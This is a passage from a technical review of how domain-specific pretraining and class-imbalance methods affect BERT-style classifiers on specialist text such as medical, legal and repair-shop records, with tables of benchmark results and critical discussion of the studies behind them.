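A third measure is the model's loss on the field's text, which is the average of −log(probability the model gives to the hidden piece). RoBERTa's loss was 1.19 on text like its own pretraining corpus, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 30%. It was 1.32 on biomedical papers, 1.63 on computer science papers and 2.10 on product reviews. Reviews looked close to the pretraining text by vocabulary but furthest from it by loss, which also depends on how hard the text is to predict, whatever the model has read before.

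The drop in loss after further pretraining on the field's text is probably more informative than the starting loss. The loss fell by 0.33 for biomedical papers, 0.29 for computer science and 0.17 for reviews, and rose by 0.08 for news, which RoBERTa's corpus already covered well. But measuring this change requires a full round of extra pretraining, and the results are comparable only between models with the same tokeniser. In *The Word and the Way*, He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) pretrained three German medical encoders on the same text. The one with a new medical vocabulary was the worst at predicting masked tokens but the best at finding medical terms on two of three datasets.

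### Further pretraining on the field or on the task

These measures describe a mismatch but don't show whether it lowers scores. Researchers test that by changing the pretraining while keeping the task the same. Domain-adaptive pretraining continues the pretraining on unlabelled text from the target field before fine-tuning. Task-adaptive pretraining does the same with the task's own training texts, ignoring their labels.

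Gururangan and colleagues tried both with RoBERTa on eight classification tasks. As a control, they also adapted it to a field unrelated to the task, to check whether extra pretraining on any text would help. The scores are F1 percentages averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Labelled texts | No adaptation | Unrelated field | Own field | Task's own texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a citation | 1,688 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 67.4 |
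| Relations in computer science papers | 3,219 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 4,169 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Role of a sentence in a medical abstract | 18,040 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Extreme partisanship in news | 515 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 |
| News topics | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 115,251 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
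| Film reviews | 20,000 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 |

Adapting to a relevant field worked better than adapting to an irrelevant one on every task, so the content of the extra text matters. The gains ranged from nothing on news topics to 12 points on the citation task, with most of the others between 0.5 and 3.5 points. The partisanship result is too noisy to be strong evidence, since its test set has only 65 articles and the scores varied by about six points between seeds.

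The fields furthest from RoBERTa's vocabulary gained the most on average. But loss fell by about the same amount for biomedical and computer science papers, while the average gains were 1.4 and 8.0 points, respectively. Gains can differ by nine points even between two tasks from the same field. Gururangan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the distance between word distributions did not predict BERT's performance across different kinds of text. A developer can use these measures to decide whether adaptation is worth trying, but not to forecast how much it will help.

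Task-adaptive pretraining improved all eight scores and was about 60 times faster than adapting to a whole field. However, the resulting models transfer poorly to other tasks. RoBERTa adapted to the texts of the medical-abstract task scored 80.4 on the chemicals-and-proteins task, worse than with no adaptation.

One of their experiments resembles the situation of a small repair shop. They kept only 500 labelled sentences from medical abstracts and treated the other 180,000 or so as unlabelled. Further pretraining on the 500 sentences raised the score only from 79.3 to 79.8. Further pretraining on the large unlabelled set raised it to 83.4, compared with 82.5 for 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers. A shop with 300 labelled records may well have thousands of unlabelled ones, and these are likely to be more useful to it than a large collection of aviation manuals. Unlabelled text from the same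 domain also gave fastText its early lead over BERT in the comparison by Edwards and colleagues.

### New vocabulary or new text

Further pretraining keeps the old tokeniser, so "naloxone" stays in four pieces. To avoid this, Gu and colleagues pretrained PubMedBERT from random weights on 14 million medical abstracts, with a vocabulary built from the same abstracts. On their benchmark of 13 medical datasets, BERT averaged 76.1, BioBERT (a BERT with further pretraining on medical abstracts) 80.3 and PubMedBERT 81.2. RoBERTa averaged only 76.5, although its pretraining corpus was ten times as large as BERT's.

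Most of the improvement came from pretraining on medical text, and much less came from the vocabulary. When Gu and colleagues used the medical vocabulary but still pretrained on general text first, the average score was 80.0, slightly below BioBERT's. PubMedBERT beat a version with BERT's vocabulary and starting weights by 1.2 points, and about three quarters of that came from a single dataset with 140 test questions. On a document classification task with 1,295 cancer abstracts for training, BERT scored 80.2, BioBERT 81.5 and PubMedBERT 82.3. That two-point improvement is real but too small to explain the larger margins by which simple models beat BERT.

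Pretraining from scratch also takes billions of words, which few fields have. Yang and colleagues, working with kidney transplant reports, tried a method that needs less text. BERT's vocabulary lacks six key terms, including "interstitial", which it splits into "inter", "st", "iti" and "al". The researchers added all six to the tokeniser of a medical BERT and continued its pretraining on 3,428 reports to produce exKidneyBERT. A second model, Kidney BERT, had the same extra pretraining but no new words.

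| Model | Finding rejection (F1) | Grading scar tissue (weighted F1) | Extracting the phrase on T-cell rejection (share of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .000 | .679 | .653 |
| Clinical BERT | .750 | .729 | .653 |
| Kidney BERT | .765 | .724 | .653 |
| exKidneyBERT | .800 | .708 | .792 |

Yang and colleagues' classification results don't really support their conclusion that extending the vocabulary is essential in specialist fields. The recall figures imply that the test set had 38 rejection cases, of which exKidneyBERT found 30 and Clinical BERT found 24. But exKidneyBERT also had about seven false alarms to Clinical BERT's two, so it made only one fewer error overall. The six terms added to the vocabulary could hardly have helped, because Yang and colleagues had removed the sentences containing them to make classification harder. On grading scar tissue, exKidneyBERT did worse than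 Clinical BERT.

The phrase-extraction result looks stronger because the six terms were in the text for that task. But BERT, BioBERT, Clinical BERT and Kidney BERT all have the same score to three decimals, which is suspicious. Different models rarely agree so closely unless they all give the same default answer. If so, the comparison is between one model that learned the task and several that didn't. The new words may have made learning possible, but one run of each model can't establish that.

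He and colleagues also found that a new vocabulary helped more with extraction than with classification. Their model with a medical vocabulary extracted diagnoses, treatments and drugs from German hospital letters with an F1 of 84.7, compared with 82.1 for a model that differed only in vocabulary. The new vocabulary lowered the scores on their two classification tasks by one and two points. This makes sense because extraction depends on exactly where a term begins and ends, while a classifier can often use the rest of the document.

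### When legal pretraining helps

Several early attempts to pretrain encoders on legal text brought little or no improvement, even though legal language is known to be peculiar. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, suspected that the test tasks were too easy, so they built a harder one, CaseHOLD, from US court decisions. When a judge cites an earlier case, the citation often includes a short statement of what that case decided (its holding). CaseHOLD removes this statement, and the model must choose the right one from five similar candidates.

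"When Does Pretraining Help?" (Zheng et al., 2021) compares CaseHOLD, a task of choosing the correct holding of a cited case, with two easier tasks: deciding whether a sentence overrules an earlier decision, and whether a clause in a website's terms of service is potentially unfair. It also controls for the total amount of pretraining, which many studies of domain pretraining ignore. A BERT model further pretrained on legal text has had more training than the original, so the paper includes another BERT given the same number of extra steps on Wikipedia.

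| Model | Overruling | Terms of service | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with word vectors | .910 | .712 | .399 |
| BERT | .958 | .722 | .613 |
| BERT, more Wikipedia | .958 | .773 | .623 |
| BERT, then court decisions | .963 | .750 | .680 |
| From scratch on court decisions, legal vocabulary | .974 | .787 | .695 |

On CaseHOLD, pretraining on court decisions raised the score by six to seven points more than extra pretraining on Wikipedia did. It could help little on the overruling task, because judges tend to use words such as "overrule" and "disapprove" when they overrule a decision, and even the BiLSTM scored .910.

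The terms-of-service results are the most relevant to why BERT underperforms. An earlier team's SVM on word counts scored .769 on this dataset, compared with .722 for BERT. More pretraining on Wikipedia raised BERT's score to .773, while the same amount on court decisions raised it only to .750. BERT's deficit therefore seems to have come more from too little pretraining than from the subject of the text. The two teams may have split the data differently, so the comparison with the SVM is only approximate.

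Zheng and colleagues propose scoring how specific a task is to a field by the average difference in task loss between BERT and the legal model before either is fine-tuned. The score was highest for CaseHOLD and lowest for terms of service, matching the order of the gains from adding court decisions. But the output layers are untrained at that point, so it isn't clear what the score measures, and three tasks are too few to test it. CaseHOLD is also an unusually good match for the legal models, since its questions come from the same collection of decisions as their pretraining text, though from different cases.

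### Fewer labels, larger gains?

If pretraining on text from the task's domain gives a model knowledge it would otherwise have to learn from labels, it should help most when labels are scarce. Zheng and colleagues found this on CaseHOLD, where the legal model led a BERT with extra pretraining on Wikipedia by 17.6 points with a single training example. The lead shrank to about six points as they added examples up to the full training set.

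Burke and colleagues made NukeLM by further pretraining RoBERTa-large on Energy Department abstracts. They then fine-tuned both models to recognise research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which makes up about 12% of the documents. With nearly 200,000 documents for fine-tuning, NukeLM's F1 was .815 and RoBERTa's was .786. NukeLM's advantage in loss generally grew as they reduced the training set, but narrowed at the smallest size, 754 documents, where both models did poorly.

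They suspect that both models overfitted the 754 documents, but too little training seems at least as likely. They kept the settings they had chosen for the full dataset, with batches of 64 and five epochs, which gave about 60 updates at a low learning rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that domain pretraining stops helping below a thousand labels. Testing that would require repeating it with more updates.

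Adapting a model to a better-matched corpus doesn't always help it find more of the rarer class either. When Burke and colleagues adapted the smaller RoBERTa and SciBERT in the same way, both missed slightly more fuel-cycle documents than before.

### Whether newer corpora have closed the gap

Rostam and Kertész still list specialised vocabulary among the main difficulties for pretrained classifiers, but their review covers studies only up to January 2024. Encoders released since then were pretrained on far more text. The multilingual mmBERT, for example, was trained on about 3 trillion word pieces, roughly a thousand times as much text as BERT.

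de Almeida, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language*, compared it with BioBERTpt, an older encoder adapted to Brazilian hospital notes. The task was to find mentions of drugs, disorders and the like, not to classify documents. On a public collection of notes, mmBERT reached a micro-F1 of .765 and the best BioBERTpt .698. On private notes about breast cancer patients they tied, at .772 and .773. Text on the public internet may simply be closer to the public notes, though the two sets also differ in size and in the terms to be found. mmBERT has a newer design as well, so the size of its corpus may not be the whole reason for its lead.

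The German results of He and colleagues come from two classification tasks. In one, the model assigned disease codes to 5,688 summaries of animal experiments, and in the other, medical specialties to 534 case reports.

| Encoder | Pretraining text | Disease codes | Specialties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeBERTa | general, 8% medical | 89.3 | 92.6 |
| GeistBERT | general | 80.7 | 92.6 |
| ChristBERT | GeistBERT, then medical | 76.0 | 94.2 |
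| ChristBERT from scratch | medical only | 89.2 | 94.6 |
| medBERT.de | medical only | 88.4 | 90.7 |

The best general encoder and the best medical one performed equally well on disease codes. GeBERTa's pretraining text included these summaries without their codes, which may have helped it. On specialties, the best medical model led by two points, with four more correct labels out of 81 and one more false alarm. The older medical model, medBERT.de, did worse than both general ones.

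ChristBERT's low score on disease codes is harder to explain. He et al. attribute it to biases left over from general pretraining, but GeBERTa, which had only broad pretraining, scored highest. ChristBERT was initialized with weights from GeistBERT, which also scored poorly on this task, so the problem may be specific to GeistBERT.

Broad corpora seem to have reduced the problem for fields that publish a lot, such as medicine, especially when the corpus deliberately includes some text from those fields. None of these newer encoders was tested on workshop shorthand, so whether broad corpora have reduced the problem there is an open question. Repair records rarely reach the public internet, so a larger web crawl won't necessarily contain more of them. In the GE Aerospace study, switching from general to aviation word vectors helped one network more than medical pretraining helped on most of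 the classification tasks above.

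## How rare classes are lost

A model can suit a field's language and still miss most of a rare class, as MedRoBERTa.nl apparently did with the Dutch monitoring reports. This happens partly because of the arithmetic of training, which applies to any classifier.

### The base rate comes before the content

Take 950 common items and 50 rare ones, and a classifier that gives each text a probability p of belonging to the common class. It gets p from a log-odds score, log(p / (1 − p)). The score is the sum of an output bias, which is the same for every text, and a part that depends on the content. Under the usual loss, −log(probability of the right class), each common item pushes the bias up by 1 − p and each rare item pushes it down by p. If training starts at p = 0.5, the total pushes are:

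up: 950 × 0.5 = 475

down: 50 × 0.5 = 25

The common class pulls 19 times as hard. As p rises, the upward push shrinks and the downward push grows, until they balance:

950 × (1 − p) = 50 × p, so p = 0.95 and the log-odds are ln 19 ≈ 2.94

At this point the classifier has learned only the base rate, so it gives every text the same 5% chance of belonging to the rare class.

The signal from the content is much weaker at first. If a word occurs in 30 of the rare items and in no common ones, the push on its weight is 30 × 0.5 = 15, while the net push on the bias is 450. Once p reaches 0.95, the push on the bias is zero and the push on the word's weight has grown to 28.5, so the model will learn the word if training runs long enough, but a short run can end before that.

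A developer who watches only average loss and accuracy could mistake a failed run for a success. The average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20 as the classifier learns the base rate, so 71% of the initial loss disappears before the model has learned anything about the texts. Accuracy is already 95% at that point.

Small batches add to the difficulty because many contain no rare items. When 5% of items are rare, a random batch of 16 has a 44% chance (0.95^16) of containing none. Three epochs over the 1,000 items give 188 updates, and about 83 of them would include no rare item. For the repair shop, with 16 key-panel records among 240, about a third of the batches would have no key-panel records.

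BERT doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, because Adam divides the push on each weight by the typical size of that push. How far a weight moves therefore depends on how consistently it is pushed in the same direction. The bias barely moves, since at a learning rate of 0.00002 it would need tens of thousands of updates to reach 2.94. But the summary vectors of different texts have a large part in common, and changing the weights on that shared part has the same effect as changing the bias. Nearly every early batch pushes those weights towards the common class, while the weights for a word found only in rare items are pushed in at most 56% of batches.

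### How many examples BERT needed

BERT can also fail on a rare class after it has fitted the training examples. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) studied this by training BERT to tag the names of people, places and other entities in news sentences. They kept a fixed number of the training sentences that contained place names, between 5 and 95, and removed the rest. BERT needed about 25 of these sentences before it began to learn the class, and its score levelled off at around 100. On biomedical text, with DNA and protein names as the rare classes, it needed nearly 50.

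Too little training doesn't explain this result. With only a few sentences that mentioned places, BERT still labelled the places in its training data about as well as before, and first got them right in earlier epochs, but it didn't recognise new places.

Pretraining may contribute to the loss of rare classes. When Tänzer and colleagues randomly changed some of the training labels, BERT first learned the common patterns, then hardly changed for several epochs, and only later memorised the wrong labels. With 30% wrong labels, its validation score in the middle phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean data. The same network without pretraining had no such phase. Discounting isolated examples that don't fit the common patterns helps when those examples are errors, but the model may also discount five correct examples of a rare class.

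This explanation is only plausible, because Tänzer and colleagues compared BERT's performance on the rare classes only with that of a modified BERT, not with that of a network trained from scratch. They also found that pretraining reduced forgetting. BERT later misclassified about 3% of the news examples it had learned, compared with 10% for the network without pretraining and 78% for a BiLSTM.

The figure of 25 examples isn't a general minimum either. It comes from a word-tagging task, and in the Dutch study BERTje recognised most of the monitoring reports even though the whole dataset contained only 21 of them. A class with distinctive wording probably needs fewer examples than one that resembles other classes.

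### A cancer grade that makes up 3% of reports

*Diagnosing Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) compared five encoders of the same size on 2,907 pathology reports from prostate cancer patients. One task was to extract the primary Gleason grade, which describes how abnormal the most common pattern of cancer cells looks. The grade was 3 in 67% of the reports, 4 in 30% and 5 in only 3%. The other tasks in the table are less skewed. The scores are F1 averaged over three runs, and the figures in brackets are presumably standard deviations.

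| Encoder | Pretraining text | Primary grade (rarest class 3%) | Secondary grade (8%) | Spread to seminal vesicles (13%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | general | .858 (.16) | .975 (.02) | .908 (.03) |
| TNLR | general, more varied | .763 (.18) | .995 (.01) | .932 (.01) |
| BioBERT | general, then medical | .933 (.04) | .991 (.01) | .915 (.02) |
| Clinical BioBERT | general, then medical and hospital notes | .959 (.03) | .992 (.01) | .920 (.01) |
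| PubMedBERT | medical only | .770 (.12) | .984 (.01) | .928 (.01) |

The encoders' results differ clearly only on the most skewed task. PubMedBERT did badly there despite its medical vocabulary, and the two encoders with both general and medical pretraining did best. Hsu and colleagues conclude that PubMedBERT overfits the rare class and that more varied pretraining text protects against this. PubMedBERT separated the three grades in its training data but mixed them up in the test data, which fits their explanation.

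However, three runs are very few for such unstable scores. A run that gets everything right except the rarest of three classes has a macro-F1 of about .66. Two runs at .96 and one at .66 would average .86, with a standard deviation of .17, which is almost exactly BERT's result. So BERT may have learned the task as well as Clinical BioBERT in two of its runs and lost grade 5 in the third. (This assumes that the F1 is macro-F1, but other averages would hardly fall so far over a class that makes up 3% of the data.)

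Hsu and colleagues found a similar pattern on MedNLI, where the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a clinical note. PubMedBERT could outperform Clinical BioBERT when the classes were balanced, matched it under moderate skew and performed worse when the classes had the same proportions as the primary grades. PubMedBERT's deficit is therefore less likely to be due to chance, although this result does little to rule out chance in the comparison with BERT.

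In the same study, the summary vectors for the primary grade began to separate by class at around epoch 6 in the encoders with medical pretraining and at around epoch 9 in BERT and TNLR. Training for the usual three epochs would have ended before either point. All five encoders had also trained on resampled data, in which rare grades appeared more often, so resampling did not reliably prevent the loss of the rarest grade.

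### When the language predicts the label

A model can also learn a separate base rate for each recognisable group of texts. Jung and van der Plas (2024), in *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on French and English sentence pairs to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first (entailment), contradicted it or did neither. In the skewed training set, each answer was equally common overall, but half of the French pairs were entailments and a sixth were contradictions, while the English pairs had the opposite proportions.

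On a balanced test set, the model's predictions shifted in the same direction. It predicted entailment for 33% of the French pairs and 23% of the English ones, and contradiction for 28% of the French pairs and 41% of the English ones. Its accuracy was .783, compared with .810 after training on balanced data. After fine-tuning, a simple classifier could identify the language from the model's summary vectors 93% of the time, up from 62% before. The model also began to treat words that had been irrelevant to the answer as evidence, simply because they were French or English.

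Jung and van der Plas reduced the effect with a separate set of class weights for each language:

weight = (texts in the language) / (number of classes × texts in the language with that label)

A French entailment gets a weight of 0.67 and a French contradiction gets 2. This weighting raised accuracy to .795, recovering about half of the accuracy lost relative to balanced training. On product reviews in six languages, weighting raised accuracy from .556 to .569, compared with .580 for balanced training.

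These experiments don't show that pretrained models are especially prone to this error. A word-count classifier would also give French words weights that favour entailment, but Jung and van der Plas didn't test one. The same error could occur with repair-shop records if one technician handled most of the key-panel jobs and had a recognisable writing style.

### Evidence that pretraining can help with rare outcomes

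The clearest test of pretraining is to train the same network with and without it. Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, using medical histories from a Japanese claims database. The histories are lists of diagnosis and medication codes, not text. They pretrained encoders of five sizes, from 2.2 million to 101 million weights, to predict missing codes in the histories of 1.6 million patients. They fine-tuned the encoders on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled patients to predict four events within a year, such as a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease (2.6% of patients) or a first prescription of the blood-pressure drug amlodipine (14.9%).

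The pretrained networks generally beat identical networks that started from random weights, though not for every size and task. The gain was clearer in the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, than in the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one.

These measures can differ a lot when positives are rare. Suppose a model finds half of the kidney disease cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients. Its precision is only 21%, because there are 37 times as many patients without the disease. Cutting the false alarms to 2.5% raises precision to 35% but barely changes the ROC area. The clearer gain in precision–recall area therefore suggests that pretraining helped most at the top of the ranking, where a few false alarms can greatly reduce precision.

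For each event, the best of the five pretrained encoders also had a larger area under the precision–recall curve than LightGBM, a set of decision trees that used counts of the same codes. This comparison somewhat favours the encoders, because it sets the best of five models against one. More importantly, Aratake and colleagues trained on equal numbers of positive and negative patients, so only the test data were skewed. The study therefore shows that pretraining on the right kind of data can improve the ranking of rare cases, but it did not test whether pretraining helps a model learn from skewed labels. Medical codes also avoid the problems that spelling, shorthand and tokenisers cause in text.

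### Simple models lose rare classes too

Class imbalance also hurts models that aren't pretrained. In the study of discharge summaries, Lu and colleagues found that some networks missed every positive case when fewer than 20% of patients had the disease. Only one of their seven networks, BERT, was pretrained, so at least some of these failures occurred without pretraining. All the networks did poorly on highly skewed tasks. For the rarest disease, with 50 positive training summaries, the best area under the precision–recall curve was .171, while a random ranking would score about .05.

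Word-count classifiers have the same difficulty, but because of their penalty on large weights rather than a short training run. Logistic regression takes little compute to train until it stops improving. The penalty usually doesn't apply to the bias, so the classifier can learn the base rate without a penalty, while every word weight has to reduce the loss by enough to offset its own. With 16 key-panel records and a strong penalty, few word weights would do so, and the classifier might never predict a key-panel repair. This may be why the logistic regression on surgical sentences found only 20% of the less common class.

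### Class weights, resampling and thresholds

Class weights multiply the loss on rare items. In the example of 950 common and 50 rare items, a weight of 19 makes each class push the bias by 475 in opposite directions at the start, so the bias doesn't move. The pushes cancel only on average. A batch of 16 with no rare items pushes the bias by 8 towards the common class, and one with two rare items pushes it by 12 towards the rare class, so training becomes noisier.

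The effect of class weights also fades during training, according to an experiment that Shi, ValizadehAslani and colleagues (2022) cite to motivate their method in *Improving Imbalanced Learning by Pre-finetuning with Data Augmentation*. A likely reason is that a large network can eventually fit every training example. Once it gives a rare example's correct class a probability of 0.999, the gradient on that class's score has a size of only 0.001, and a class weight of 19 raises it to only 0.019.

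Resampling shows the model rare items more often, which on average has the same effect as weighting them. It doesn't add new examples, so the model may memorise the few it has. Shi and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from a film-review training set and fine-tuned BERT with and without oversampling. Oversampling lowered the F1 on negative reviews from .845 to .837, although the difference is only about twice its standard error.

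Threshold adjustment changes the probability at which a trained model predicts the rare class, without retraining it. If the model's probabilities are accurate, lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% gives the same decisions as training with a weight of 19 on the rare class, because both shift the log-odds by ln 19. That threshold treats a missed rare item as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be more than the developer wants.

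The probability threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 the model can reach. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Labelling one more item as rare, when its probability of being rare is q, adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if q is greater than half of the current F1. If the best F1 is 0.5, the threshold should be 0.25.

A new threshold helps only if the model ranks rare items above common ones. If the model learned only the base rate and gives every text the same 5% probability, no threshold can separate them. The developer also needs enough rare items in the validation data to set the threshold well, and BERT may have had too few on the Chinese hospital notes. Still, changing the threshold takes almost no extra work, and unfortunately the studies of more complex methods below don't compare against it.

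### Two-stage fine-tuning

In *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning*, ValizadehAslani, Shi and colleagues (2022) tried to give rare classes an early advantage. They first trained only BERT's top layer and classification head, using a loss called LDAM that requires the right class to beat the others by a margin, which is larger for rarer classes. They then fine-tuned the whole model with the ordinary loss. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with using LDAM throughout. The scores are micro-F1 averaged over five runs.

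| Training data | Test data | Ordinary | LDAM | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 discussion groups, ten of them cut to 59 texts | balanced | .677 | .715 | .767 |
| 20 discussion groups, shrinking steadily to 27 texts | balanced | .662 | .721 | .767 |
| Film-review sentences, one negative for every five positive | balanced | .882 | .887 | .896 |
| Paragraphs from drug labels, five uneven classes | as skewed as the training data | .902 | .900 | .912 |

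The gains are large on the discussion groups but only one point on the drug labels, the only dataset with natural imbalance. One reason may be that the discussion-group test set is balanced. A model trained on ten times as many texts from some groups as from others starts with a log-odds preference of 2.3 for the larger groups. That preference is wrong in a balanced test set, so any method that weakens it will raise the score. Adjusting the thresholds might have achieved part of the gain without retraining. On the drug labels, the preference was correct, so there was less to gain.

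The two-stage models also trained for up to three more epochs than the ordinary models. This probably matters less here than in other studies, since ValizadehAslani and colleagues had tried up to six epochs for ordinary fine-tuning and used the number that worked best. But they didn't test the extra stage with an ordinary loss, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the larger margins. Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on film reviews, and training the head first and then the whole model scored .864, the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

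Their own method uses a balanced set of machine-paraphrased texts for the first stage. It raised the score from .643 to .678 on the discussion groups. On the drug labels, which are the natural data, the score rose from .894 to .905, again a gain of about one point.

All three methods that ValizadehAslani and colleagues tested had an F1 of zero on the smallest discussion group, which had 27 training texts. The group covers miscellaneous talk about religion and probably overlaps with other groups on religious subjects, so its small size may not be the only cause.

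### Adding artificial examples

Augmentation creates extra training texts from existing ones. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, August 2026) is the most thorough recent test, comparing 11 methods on seven datasets. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with 5,000 training texts. The table shows macro-F1 scores for three sets of texts labelled by emotion. In the last set, the largest class is more than 500 times the size of the smallest.

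| Added texts | 6 emotions | 13 emotions | 28 emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .801 | .460 | .182 |
| Copies with random punctuation | .869 | .596 | .284 |
| Translations into German and back | .850 | .595 | .277 |
| Existing texts from the same class (EmbSMOTE) | .860 | .597 | .292 |
| Paraphrases by a generative model | .823 | .557 | .237 |
| New texts by a generative model (CIEGAD) | .821 | .521 | .229 |

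EmbSMOTE picks a point between the vectors of two texts from the same class, then adds a copy of the text in that class closest to that point. It therefore adds only duplicates of existing texts. Inoshita concludes that augmentation works when the added texts fit their class, and that generative models do worse because some of the texts they produce don't.

A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the augmented models trained for longer. Every method doubled the training set while the number of epochs stayed at three, so the augmented models got about 940 updates and the plain model got about 470. Random punctuation probably teaches a model little about emotions, yet it added ten points or more on the two larger emotion sets. Training the plain model for six epochs would have tested this explanation, but the benchmark has no such run. Extra updates can't explain why copies beat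 generated texts, since both kinds of model got the same number, so Inoshita's explanation for that difference remains reasonable.

The generative models were also small, with 8 billion parameters. Replacing Llama 3.1 with the newer Qwen3 raised CIEGAD's score on the 28 emotions from .229 to .281, which was no longer significantly below EmbSMOTE's .292. A larger model might score even higher.

Generated texts did slightly better than copies only with small training sets. On the 13 emotions, CIEGAD scored .079 and EmbSMOTE .074 with 500 texts, and .200 and .184 with 1,000. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. At 500 texts, even the augmented models got only about 95 updates, and scores below .08 suggest that they had hardly started to learn. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well augmentation would work for a properly trained model on a few hundred documents.

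Augmentation can help with emotions that have 20 to 250 examples, where the methods Inoshita tested differed most. Emotions with at least 250 examples had F1 scores between .62 and .90 with every method. For emotions with fewer than 20, copying, punctuation and translation left F1 at zero in every run. CIEGAD sometimes scored between .07 and .33 on these emotions, but too rarely to change its average.

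### Classes too small to multiply

One method did help with very small classes. Tänzer and colleagues replaced BERT's classification head with a prototype for each class, which is the average vector of its examples. Their model, ProtoBERT, compares a new word's vector with each prototype:

probability of class k = exp(−distance to prototype k) / sum of exp(−distance) over all classes

ProtoBERT learns no bias terms for the named classes, so a learned bias can't favor a class with thousands of examples over one with 15. With 15 sentences containing place names, it scored 40 points of F1 higher than ordinary BERT. Its training also sampled the rare classes more heavily, which may account for part of the gain. With all the training data, it did about as well as BERT on news and slightly worse on biomedical text (73.9 against 75.4). It isn't clear whether prototypes would work as well for whole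 documents, where the relevant text may be a small part of the average.

The other option is to label more examples. To go from 16 key-panel training records to 50, the repair shop would have to label about 500 more records chosen at random. It could label far fewer by first searching for records that mention a panel, a membrane or buttons, but key-panel repairs described in other words would then stay rare in the training data.

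## What a pretrained model keeps after fine-tuning on little data

If the repair shop's training records never contain the word "keypad", fine-tuning has no examples that connect the word with a label. The model's response to it then depends largely on the starting weights, which for a pretrained model come from its pretraining text. Associations learned from that text can help or hurt. For logistic regression, a theorem separates what the training data determine from what the starting weights determine.

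### The theorem for logistic regression

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, consider a classifier with one weight per feature and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Training minimises the usual loss over all training examples:

loss = sum of log(1 + e^(−y × w·x))

Here x holds the features of one text, such as its word counts, y is its label, and w·x is the weighted sum of the features. The theorem has two conditions. The training texts must leave some directions of the feature space uncovered, as they do when a word never occurs in them, and the loss must have a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then ends at

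final weights = w* + (part of the starting weights orthogonal to the training texts)

The first term, w*, depends only on the training data, so it is the same whatever the starting weights. The second term covers every direction in which no training text has a component. In those directions the final weights equal the starting weights.

Each training example changes the weights by a multiple of its own features, so if a feature is zero in every training text, its weight never changes.

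Suppose a classifier uses two words to separate key-panel repairs (+1) from other repairs (−1), and pretraining has given "panel" a weight of 0.5 and "keypad" a weight of 2. Ten training records each contain "panel" once, and eight of them are key-panel repairs. At the first update, those eight push the weight of "panel" up by 8 × 0.38 and the other two push it down by 2 × 0.62, so it rises. It settles at ln 4 = 1.39 whatever its starting weight, because a record with "panel" then has an 80% chance of being a key-panel repair, as in the data. The weight of "keypad" stays at 2 because none of the records contain that word.

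A new record that mentions only a keypad therefore gets an 88% chance of being a key-panel repair, compared with 50% from a classifier that started from zero.

Pretraining on web text might connect "board" with keyboards and give it the same weight of 2 as "keypad", but technicians in this shop use "board" for the processor's circuit board. The classifier then gives a processor repair described with "board" an 88% chance of being a key-panel repair, so a starting weight of zero would have been better.

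The same thing can happen with words that do occur in the training data. If "key" and "panel" always appear together in the ten records, the data determine only the sum of their weights, which must be 1.39. If the weights start at 0.2 for "key" and 1.8 for "panel", they end at −0.11 and 1.49, because training doesn't change the difference between them. If both started at zero, both would end at 0.69.

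Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset leaves the weights at their starting values in more directions. The shop's 240 training records cover at most 240 directions, so with a vocabulary of 1,403 words, as in the GE texts, the weights would keep their starting values in at least 1,163 directions. A narrow dataset has the same effect, since records with identical word counts together cover only one direction.

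But the second condition often fails on such data. When the data has more words than records, some set of weights usually classifies every training record correctly. The loss then keeps falling as those weights grow, so it has no minimum. The weights keep their starting values in the uncovered directions, but in the other directions they depend on when training stops. A penalty on large weights also changes the result, because it pulls the weight of an unseen word towards zero.

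### Where the linear picture stops

BERT has no separate output weight for each word. If a word piece occurs in no training record, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change its input vector but does change the layers that process it. Training on records about panels can therefore improve or worsen the prediction for a record about keypads. The classification head starts with random weights, so what it keeps in directions the training records don't cover is noise that doesn't come from pretraining.

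Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how closely fine-tuning resembles fitting a linear model. They described each text by its gradient, which records how a small change in each of RoBERTa's weights would change the output for that text, and fitted a linear model to these gradients. They used 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. With 16 examples per class, the linear model was 88.3% accurate on film-review sentences and full fine-tuning was 89.0% accurate. For classifying questions by type, the figures were 56.0% and 80.3%. Fine-tuning consistently passed all their tests for near-linear behaviour on eight of the 14 tasks.

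These results come from fine-tuning with a prompt, which turns the task into filling in the blank in a sentence such as "It was ___". With a new classification head instead of a prompt, the linear model fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where it had been only three points behind. The theorem is therefore a less reliable guide to the standard way of fine-tuning BERT, which uses such a head.

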